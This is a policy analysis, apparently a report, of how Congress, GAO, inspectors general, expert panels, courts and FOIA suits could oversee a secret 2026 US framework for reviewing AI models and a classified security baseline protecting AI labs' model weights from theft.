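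Publishing line 4 carries the most risk. Leading intelligence services would probably learn little from it, because they can probe the labs themselves and Nevo has already written publicly that no existing facility could withstand their most determined efforts. It might still encourage a less capable government to attack. The panel could reasonably give officials six months to strengthen the baseline before it publishes that line, as long as nobody could extend the delay indefinitely. The panel could also use a fixed scale of verdicts, as Britain's oversight board for Huawei in effect did when it moved to "only limited assurance".

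The totals in lines 5 and 6 are safe only because they combine several labs. If testers had visited just one lab, its name would be easy to guess. Comparing years can also expose a lab. If a seventh lab joined and the number of successful thefts jumped from five to nine, readers might suspect the newcomer. To prevent this, the panel could publish averages over two or three years, but the public would then be slower to notice a real decline in security.

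### De Mooy's list

In an August 2026 article, De Mooy suggests what the government should publish about its pre-release reviews of AI models. She accepts that some technical findings should stay classified, but not "the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself". Her proposals are about decisions to release a model, not a lab's defences against theft, but most would also suit a security baseline.

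| What De Mooy would publish about model reviews | An equivalent for a security baseline |
|---|---|
| The kinds of ability that trigger a review, and the standard of evidence | Which labs and data centres must comply |
| The number of models reviewed each year | The number of inspections and mock attacks |
| How long reviews took | How long labs took to correct weaknesses |
| The outcomes, from a fixed list of possible decisions | The number of labs that passed, failed or passed a retest |
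| Prompt notice of any restriction, with the reason | Notice of a failure once the lab has corrected it |

The last row needs the biggest change. The government can promptly announce that it has restricted a model without making the model easier to steal, but promptly announcing that a particular lab had failed a security test would show thieves which lab to target. The government should therefore delay that notice until the lab has fixed the problem, up to a set time limit, so that a lab could not keep its failure secret by never fixing it.

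Her list would also leave a large gap if officials applied it unchanged to a baseline. The public would learn whether officials enforced the standard, but not whether the standard was adequate. Only a verdict from someone who had read the baseline, like the one in line 4 of the fictional summary, would fill that gap.

De Mooy also proposes that officials who stop reporting should have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and that they should keep a public log of any extensions or waivers. If the lapses continued, the framework would expire or Congress would have to renew it. Automatic expiry would be a poor penalty for a security baseline, because it would free the labs from the standard when the agency was at fault. Congress could instead keep the standard in force and withhold part of the agency's budget until the missing report appeared.

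## Who could check the secret US framework for reviewing AI models in 2026?

De Mooy's proposals were about a framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release, which US officials finished at the end of July 2026 and the White House decided not to publish. The framework governs which models the government examines and who gets to use them early. It is the closest known case of a secret government standard for AI developers, though it is not a security baseline like those for nuclear plants, because it does not govern how AI labs protect their models from theft. Senators, journalists and campaigners have spent months trying to find out what it contains.

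### What the order set up

The framework comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process to test a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", such as how well it can break into computer systems. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

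By the same deadline, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help the government choose them. These partners might be critical infrastructure companies that want to use the model to strengthen their defences before attackers can get it. The order rules out using any of this as authority for a compulsory licence.

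In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks.

Developers had reason to cooperate with the voluntary reviews because they knew officials had other ways to stop a release. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led it to suspend two models worldwide. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit about the framework, the department based the directive on an export-control power that it had never used to control access to an AI model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In June OpenAI also limited the release of its new models at the government's request.

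Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on meetings at the White House on 4 August. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the reviews.

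Under the reported terms, covered models would have to stay in high-security environments during the 30 days, with limits on which employees could access them and detailed logs of who did. If the report is accurate, the government has written at least a few rules about guarding unreleased models. But these rules apply only during a review that the developer has agreed to, and outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are.

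### The case for secrecy and the objections

The White House has not published a full defence of keeping the framework secret, and it did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*). An unnamed official told Axios that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported two other defences, that national security requires secrecy and that the document is still evolving. Officials gave more detailed reasons in October, when they had to justify withholding the documents from Protect Democracy.

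Officials have the strongest case for hiding the benchmarks. A published list of tests would show foreign spies which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. A developer who knew the threshold could also train a model to score just below it.

There is also a reasonable case for hiding the names of the trusted partners. The government says it chose them from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. Publishing the names would reveal those companies' customers to their competitors and show hackers which organisations had an unreleased model worth stealing.

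The argument for hiding the framework's text is weaker. Officials may want to change it quickly as models improve, without defending each change in public. They also need lawyers and colleagues to speak frankly while they are writing it. Keeping the text private doesn't violate the order, which doesn't require publication.

Many critics accept that some secrecy may be justified. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework, while acknowledging that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right backed the letter (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release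 of White House AI framework*).

Others doubt that secret rules can work when joining is optional. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release the framework "baffling" in Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the meetings would not volunteer for a process they knew too little about. Protect Democracy said that outsiders cannot tell whether officials choose trusted partners on merit or as a favour.

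Ongoing changes to the text are a poor reason to hide it, because agencies often publish rules and then amend them. The NRC has publicly revised its threat regulation while keeping secret the number of attackers it assumes. Officials could likewise publish the framework's procedure and withhold its tests.

The largest companies have also had much more access to the framework than the public has. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July, according to a Politico report that Fortune (2026) summarised. A White House official said that the administration was also talking to many more companies. The companies' staff may not have copies of the final text, however. According to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, officials presented it at an early-August meeting but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies were essentially relying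 on memory. The ban on scans and photographs may have prevented a leak, but it makes compliance harder because companies cannot check their procedures against a text they do not have.

### Requests from Congress

The government moved early to stop publishing its own assessments of AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models and had published some results, including evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the unit. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported, citing the newspaper, that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports.

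Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter on 26 June to Cairncross and the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement in testing models, but asked the officials to let CAISI continue its work and publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Neither official is known to have answered publicly, although the request was modest and came from the president's own party.

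Outsiders could also compare the government's published evaluations of a model with their own tests. Under the order, agencies share the new classified assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so most outsiders will be unable to make that comparison.

On 4 August five Democratic senators wrote to officials at the White House and several departments to ask what public process and standards the administration uses to decide that a model is too risky to release freely (U.S. Senate, 2026). They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. CyberScoop quoted their argument that an administration using powers delegated by Congress, such as export controls, must keep Congress "fully apprised of its actions and procedures".

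Mark Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), and Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly are also members. If they had to write a letter to learn how the administration judged a model's risks, their committee had probably not had a full briefing by then. They may have received one in private since.

Congress had done little more in public two months later. On 24 September Todd Young, a Republican on the same committee, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to arrange formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers about threats from AI, according to *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026). *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that in October two Democratic senators asked officials how much the industry had influenced the framework, which was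 still unreleased.

### Who else could demand the text

Protect Democracy alleged in September that Congress had not seen the framework. A plaintiff's allegation is weak evidence on this point, because officials may have shown the framework to members privately. But in October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed who had access to it as an open question, and by early December no committee, inspector general or GAO team had publicly said it had read it.

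If a committee asked it to, GAO could compare the July draft, the companies' edits and the final text, as with the nuclear standard, and report which changes matched a company's request. This would largely answer the senators' question about industry influence without revealing the benchmarks.

GAO would also have better access to the framework than to a standard written by the NSA alone. The Treasury Department helped lead the work, and the department as a whole is not an intelligence agency, so GAO has its ordinary right to the department's files. But the president or the White House budget director can prevent GAO from suing for a record by certifying that it qualifies for the freedom-of-information exemption for internal deliberations and that releasing it would substantially impair the government's operations. The government has already claimed that exemption for the framework.

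The inspectors general of the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments could probably read any copies their departments hold. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which received the customer lists, would be harder to check because it belongs to the Executive Office of the President, which has no inspector general of its own.

### The freedom-of-information suit

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives citizens one tool that doesn't depend on an overseer. Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless they fall under one of nine exemptions. Someone who gets a refusal or no timely answer can sue.

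Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against threats to American democracy, asked four agencies on 7 August for the text of the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the companies involved. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration had set up under the same order. The group said it did not want classified information such as the benchmarks and thresholds.

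The group asked for its records request to be handled quickly. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) sets out the courts' test for an urgent request: it must concern a pressing public matter, delay must threaten a significant interest, and the records must be about federal government activity. Protect Democracy argued that new models were passing through the reviews every few weeks, so a late answer would be of little use. Congress was also about to decide whether to renew the legal protections that GOLD EAGLE's information sharing depends on.

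The requests made little progress at first. The national cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it lacked resources. The White House science office asked for its request to be sent another way. The Commerce and Treasury departments had not answered the request for faster processing when Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

The lawsuit probably produced results sooner than waiting would have. On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report that narrowed the request to four categories of records, and on 30 October, 12 weeks after the original request, the government answered for all four agencies. Such delays are common. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, Adam Marshall noted that the government's backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and that the Education Department took an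 average of 171 days to complete even a simple request.

The government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It said it could not reasonably separate any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials had declined to produce the documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. But an agreement to search for records and respond by a certain date would not normally stop an agency from claiming exemptions.

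The government relied on four of them:

- Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national security or foreign policy.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another law requires agencies to withhold. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information.
- Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president.

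### What the list of withheld records revealed

People who challenge a refusal have to argue about documents they have never seen. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a federal appeals court required the government to supply a detailed list of what it was withholding and why. Such a list is now called a Vaughn index. The index that Protect Democracy received describes three kinds of record.

| Withheld records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
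|---|---|---|---|
| A document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could use a covered model before release | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index revealed more than officials had volunteered in three months. The framework is seven pages long, so it probably leaves much to officials' judgement. The government had begun approving trusted partners by 25 June, about five weeks before it finished the framework meant to govern their selection. The only record the government cited about its legal authority is a draft of the executive order itself, written nine days before Trump signed the final version. Protect Democracy had complained that nobody could identify a law behind the programme,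 and the index did not name one. The index also listed no document described as setting out the terms for companies that join GOLD EAGLE.

In the index, the government also claimed Exemption 1, which applies only to classified information, for the framework. But in August the unnamed official had implied that the framework was unclassified, and the order classifies only the benchmarking. Officials may have classified the text later, or it may contain details of the classified tests. The 2009 executive order on classification allows an agency to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if senior officials review that document individually.

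The index did not show what the framework requires, which companies have joined, or how many models the government has reviewed. Readers learned that a procedure existed and that officials were using part of it, but not whether the reviews would catch a dangerous model.

### What a judge can read, and why judges usually defer

A federal judge can settle the dispute without making the documents public. FOIA lets judges read withheld records privately. Congress extended this power to classified records in 1974, after the Supreme Court had ruled that it did not cover them. Judges, like members of Congress, do not need a security clearance.

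Judges are supposed to consider an agency's refusal to release records afresh, interpret the exemptions narrowly and expect the agency to justify its decision, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in another case. In practice, they often rely on sworn statements from officials without reading the records. When an agency says that releasing something would damage national security, judges usually accept a plausible and reasonably detailed explanation unless other evidence contradicts it or suggests bad faith.

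Judges understandably defer to agencies because they rarely know what a foreign intelligence service has already learned, and so may not recognise when a harmless-looking fact would supply what it is missing. They also cannot undo a disclosure. However, an agency that has classified too much will seldom have to defend its decision against anyone who knows as much as it does.

Judges do sometimes catch mistakes. In 2024, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, where Protect Democracy later sued, found that 19 documents the CIA had withheld in full were already public. The plaintiff had filed copies with the court. The judge ordered the CIA to produce the documents and justify any remaining redactions in a new index. Protect Democracy cannot prove a mistake this way, because nobody has published a copy of the framework.

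Each exemption is still open to challenge. The order's wording suggests that most of the framework did not need to be classified. The official's remark to Axios also suggests this, although judges tend to give little weight to anonymous comments in the press. The 2015 cybersecurity law mainly protects technical information about threats and defences that companies share with the government, and a procedure written by officials does not obviously qualify. The protection for internal deliberations generally ends when officials adopt a final policy, but the government could reply that the protection for communications with the president can also cover final documents.

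Agencies normally have to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the protected parts, which would help Protect Democracy if only a few sentences describe the tests. But according to FOIA Advisor, a court ruled in 2026 that agencies need not do this for records properly withheld under Exemption 3. If the judge in this case agreed, and accepted that the cybersecurity law covers the framework, the government could keep all seven pages secret because of a few protected passages.

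Protect Democracy would find it harder to obtain the names of the trusted partners. A company's customer list is a typical example of confidential commercial information, and the security argument for hiding the names is also stronger.

Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and none was publicly known in early December. A judge could eventually order officials to publish the framework, but would not have to decide whether 30 days is long enough for a review or whether the NSA's threshold is set at the right level. If the judge upheld the secrecy, the public would learn only that the government had a lawful reason to withhold the text.

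## Which mechanisms could assure the public about a classified baseline for AI labs?

A judge might order officials to publish the framework for reviewing AI models, but would be much less likely to make them publish the decisive parts of a security baseline. The public would have to rely on others to check that the baseline is binding, adequate, current, enforced and based on evidence, and no single overseer can check all five.

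### What each mechanism can establish

The ratings below assume that each overseer gets the files it needs. "Strong" means its public findings could give a citizen good reason to believe the claim, "partial" means they would settle some of it, and "weak" means they would settle very little.

| Mechanism | Binding | Adequate | Current | Enforced | Set on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Strong: Congress writes the law behind it | Weak: members can give only a general verdict | Partial: they can order a revision, but perhaps only in secret | Partial: they can demand test results, but run no tests | Partial: open hearings work if someone supplies publishable findings |
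| GAO | Strong: auditors can report who must comply | Partial: they can compare it with other standards | Partial: they can date each change, but may report years later | Partial: they can examine a sample of inspections | Strong: they can match changes in drafts to companies' objections |
| Inspectors general | Strong: they can see whether officials treat it as compulsory | Partial: undercover tests can expose gaps in the rules | Partial: they can keep reporting an overdue revision | Strong: they can check the inspectors' work | Partial: they can read the drafts, but some secretaries can halt the inquiry |
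| Cleared expert panel | Partial: it can report this, but adds little to the law | Strong: members can make their own estimate of the attackers | Strong if it reports yearly, weak if it disbands | Partial: it can interpret test results | Strong: it can check the analysts' reasoning |
| Mock attacks by a separate body | Weak: a lab may have volunteered | Weak: testers normally stay within the baseline | Weak: labs can pass an outdated test | Strong if frequent and unannounced | Weak: results do not show how officials chose the rules |
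| The agency's own summary | Partial: it can cite the law | Weak: the agency is judging its own work | Partial: it can give the date of the last revision | Partial: it can give totals, but the agency chooses which | Weak: the agency can leave out dissent |
| Freedom-of-information suit | Partial: it may expose the legal basis | Weak: a judge rules on secrecy, not quality | Partial: an index of withheld records gives dates | Weak: labs' test results are probably exempt | Weak: internal deliberations are usually exempt |

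Only the expert panel rates as strong on adequacy. The best evidence for that rating comes from the National Academies' study of spent fuel and the privacy board's report on phone records. But panels are easy to disband, as the Cyber Safety Review Board showed. GAO's rating on evidence rests mainly on its 2006 nuclear review, and the inspectors general's rating on enforcement rests partly on the inquiry that followed the Y-12 break-in.

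A panel and a testing body need each other, because without test results the panel can judge only how well the baseline would work if the labs followed it.

### What RAND learned from other industries

Overseers also need a regulator to oversee. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examined seven American systems for making companies follow security standards, in industries including nuclear, chemicals and health care. It concluded that such a system needs an organisation with enough authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or lost benefits for companies that fall short. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and gaps in security were more common.

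The study set out four options for AI labs.

| Option | Who would have to comply | How compliance would be checked | RAND's rating for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk general-purpose AI | Inspections, audits, quarterly risk reports and government attempts to break in | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that choose to sell to the government | Outside audits and regular scans for weaknesses | Medium |
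| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Outside audits and regular scans for weaknesses | Medium-low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Nobody | No common system | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. Mitch and colleagues did not recommend one option for every case. They thought strict government standards might be justified if AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, but warned that this option would cost companies the most. Feldman and colleagues start from the premise that lab security is a national security responsibility, which favours strict government standards.

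Under the government-enforced option, a new institute in the Commerce Department could order repairs, impose rising penalties, suspend a lab's operations and publicly disclose violations. The standards would include goals for stopping foreign states, but RAND's outline does not include anyone outside the regulator to judge whether those goals are high enough. That omission would matter more for a classified standard than for a public one, which any expert can criticise.

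### Proposals from 2026

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) examines the cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409, which is already classified. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, though cleared agencies would still make the final decision. It also recommends that the government publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

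These research centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. They are less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a centre that criticised the NSA's standard could be criticising part of the department that appointed it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed oversight provisions. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would set minimum requirements through public rulemaking. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. They would also have to hire an independent auditor each year to check that they followed the plan.

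The largest developers, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether their plans and practices were adequate. The assessor would report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have to publish each report within 30 days, with a justification for anything it removed.

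This would give the public much more than it has now, but the definition of adequacy is poorly suited to theft. Assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. A foreign government could gain a large military advantage from stolen weights without causing such an incident, so an assessor could approve a lab even if a foreign intelligence service could steal its weights.

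The developer would also choose its own assessor, and might prefer a lenient one. The bill has some protections against this. The under secretary could revoke an assessor's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk, and GAO would report each year on whether the assessors were independent of the industry. However, people harmed by a disaster could sue an assessor only for wilful misconduct.

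The FRONTIER Act contains no classified standard. It allows a classified annex only in notices to Congress about emergency orders restricting a model, and those notices would go to the commerce and judiciary committees, not the intelligence committees. If Congress later added a classified baseline, it would have to provide clearances for the assessors and decide whether the intelligence committees should receive the results. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action by September beyond sending the bill to two committees. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors was pushing that month for a committee vote and for new language on containing models.

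Cybersecurity Dive reported that an earlier and broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would have had CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, certify the assessors. The technology policy newsletter Policy Gradients argued that CAISI could be useful without being a regulator, by developing trusted test methods while other officials issued licences and enforced the rules. The same division of work would suit a security baseline, because the people who designed the tests would have no enforcement record to defend.

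Josh Gottheimer, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence subcommittee that covers the NSA, wants compulsory reviews of powerful models. When Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Gottheimer said that its voluntary approach "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). In September he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the bill would give the NSA full access to test models before release, to see whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

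| Proposal | What it would cover | Classified standard | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced option from Mitch and colleagues | Labs' security | None in the outline | A Commerce Department institute, with government testers |
| Federation of American Scientists | Models' cyber abilities | Yes, the existing benchmark | Federally funded research centres |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk, including the security of weights | None | Private auditors and licensed assessors, with GAO reporting on the assessors' independence |
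| American AI Security Act | Models' dangerous abilities before release | None in the account by Mills | The NSA |

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were debating another approach in September, which would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. In a letter the next day, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged senators to let the government set binding standards and to require independent audits. A duty to take reasonable steps would let companies decide more of the standard than the coalition wanted.

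### A worked arrangement for five labs

In the following hypothetical arrangement, Congress has passed a law covering five labs, and the work is divided so that no agency is the only judge of its own standard.

The Commerce Department would issue a public rule stating which labs must comply, the penalties for not complying, and which broad types of attacker the labs must stop. A classified annex would contain the details that would help an attacker or expose an intelligence source. The NSA would supply the intelligence, but Commerce would write and sign the annex, so GAO would have its ordinary right to the department's drafts. The law would also give GAO the right to see the NSA's threat assessment.

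CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, belongs to a different department from both Commerce and the NSA. It would test each lab four times a year without warning, using some testers on loan from the NSA. Twenty tests a year in total would be too few to prove the labs secure, but they would reveal serious weaknesses much sooner than waiting for a theft would.

The National Academies would choose a panel of seven experts to judge each year whether the baseline is adequate. Congress would fund the panel directly, so no agency could dismiss its members or cut off their funding. Members would serve a single five-year term, and officials would have 90 days to decide on each member's security clearance.

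The Commerce Department's inspector general would investigate complaints, including those from lab employees, and could read the NSA's and CISA's files about the baseline. Officials who withheld a file for more than 30 days would have to tell Congress why. This rule would cover quiet refusals like those Joseph Cuffari, the homeland security inspector general, complained about.

| Who | What they would see | When |
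|---|---|---|
| Cleared security staff at each lab | The annex and their own lab's test results | The annex as soon as it changes, and results within a week |
| CISA's testers | The annex and the lab's security plan | Before each test |
| Expert panel | The annex, threat assessment, drafts, companies' comments and all test results | From September each year, or immediately after a serious failure |
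| GAO | The same files, plus the panel's records | Every third year |
| Inspector general | Any government file about the baseline | At any time |
| Intelligence and commerce committees | The annex and the panel's classified report | The report by 1 February |
| The public | The rule, a notice of each change to the annex, and a summary signed by the panel | The summary on 15 March |

The agencies would have 30 days to remove protected details from the panel's draft summary. If they and the panel still disagreed about a passage, the panel would leave it out, tell readers about the omission, and publish the rest on time. Every third year, GAO would publish its own review and examine in it whether officials had weakened the annex after companies objected.

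### What happens when a lab fails

Suppose that on 10 May a CISA tester with an ordinary employee's access copies a dummy file of model weights out of one of the labs. CISA tells the lab and the Commerce Department the same day. The lab has 72 hours to search its records for signs that anyone has stolen real weights the same way.

Officials then have to find out whether the lab followed the baseline. If it broke a rule, it gets 90 days, until 8 August, to fix the problem and pass a retest. If it followed every rule and still lost the file, the baseline is at fault and the other four labs probably have the same weakness, so Commerce must warn them and revise the annex.

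If the lab passes its retest, Commerce then publishes its name and the dates of the failure and the repair. If it fails again, it starts paying daily fines and gets a final deadline of 6 November, 180 days after the first test. A lab that misses this deadline must move its most valuable weights to a site that meets the baseline. Commerce names the lab only after the move, when the weak site has little left to steal.

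Officials might hesitate to enforce that last step against a company whose customers depended on the site. The panel would therefore have to report any extension to Congress at once and to the public in its next summary. The following March, citizens might read:

> Testers tried 20 times to steal a dummy file from five laboratories and succeeded twice. One of the breached laboratories had broken a rule, but the other had followed every rule, so officials tightened the annex in June. Both have since passed a retest. We believe a laboratory meeting the baseline would now stop criminal groups and dishonest employees, but we do not believe it would stop a determined effort by the most capable foreign intelligence services.

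### Objections to the arrangement

Few people have both a high-level clearance and recent experience of defending an AI lab, and the labs can usually pay them more than the government can. But the panel would need only seven members, and they could have different skills. One might know about hardware tampering and another about foreign spies. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposed could lend the panel technical staff and secure rooms. Finding testers would be harder, because 20 realistic intrusions a year would keep a skilled team busy. If CISA could not hire enough good testers, it should run fewer tests and say so rather than run easy ones, which would make the labs look safer than they were.

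A yearly verdict may also be too slow for AI. A lab can rebuild much of its network within a year, and attackers can use new models to find weaknesses faster. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring assessors to report within seven days if they decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment after an incident or a major change to a model. The panel could follow the same rules, and Commerce could revise the annex at any time. The public would still learn about some problems months later. But some defences, such as new hardware in data centres, would take more than a year to build, so a faster verdict would not always improve the labs' security sooner.

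With only five labs, even a total can reveal which one failed. If four labs announced that they had passed every test, everybody would know that the fifth had not. Labs would want to make such announcements to reassure customers, so the law would have to forbid them from publishing their results before the panel did. It would also help if each year's results covered tests up to 31 August, because the last 180-day deadline would then fall on 27 February, before the summary appeared. Rumours could still spread while a lab was making repairs, especially if it suddenly postponed a product. That is a real drawback, though the most capable spies are probably probing all five labs anyway.

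Every additional reader of the annex is another person a spy could bribe or hack, but most readers would work at the labs. If each of the five labs needed 40 cleared employees to carry out the annex, 200 lab employees would read it. Seven panel members, five panel staff, six GAO auditors and four people from the inspector general's office would add 22 readers, or 11 per cent. These 22 would be unusually valuable targets because they could compare the weaknesses of all five labs. They should read the files in secure rooms and take no copies, as developers could require of auditors under the FRONTIER Act. But officials should not restrict access so tightly that the people who must fix a problem cannot read about it, as happened with the finding about shoes at airport checkpoints.

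Overseers may gradually adopt the agency's view, particularly if they hear mostly from its staff. Limiting members to single terms, publishing dissents and having GAO review the panel's work would reduce this risk. Before each year's tests, the panel could also write down how many attempted thefts it expected to succeed. If it predicted one and the testers managed six, readers would know that the panel had been too optimistic. Such forecasts could not reveal a mistake that the panel and the testers shared, such as overlooking a method known only to foreign spies.

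The most serious objection is that a public standard would need fewer of these mechanisms. RAND's security levels are already public, and the FRONTIER Act would set its requirements through public rulemaking. People without a clearance could then point out weak requirements, so the government would not have to rely on a small panel to notice them. Swire also argued that secrecy protects computer systems less than it protects military bases. A foreign intelligence service already knows that a well-run lab limits who can copy its weights.

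A public standard would still need overseers. The labs' test results would have to stay secret until the labs had repaired the faults, so someone would have to check the results on the public's behalf. People with clearances would also have to compare the standard with secret intelligence about foreign spies. Congress could keep the classified annex as small as possible, and perhaps avoid having one, by requiring officials to explain to the panel how publishing each item would help an attacker or expose a source.
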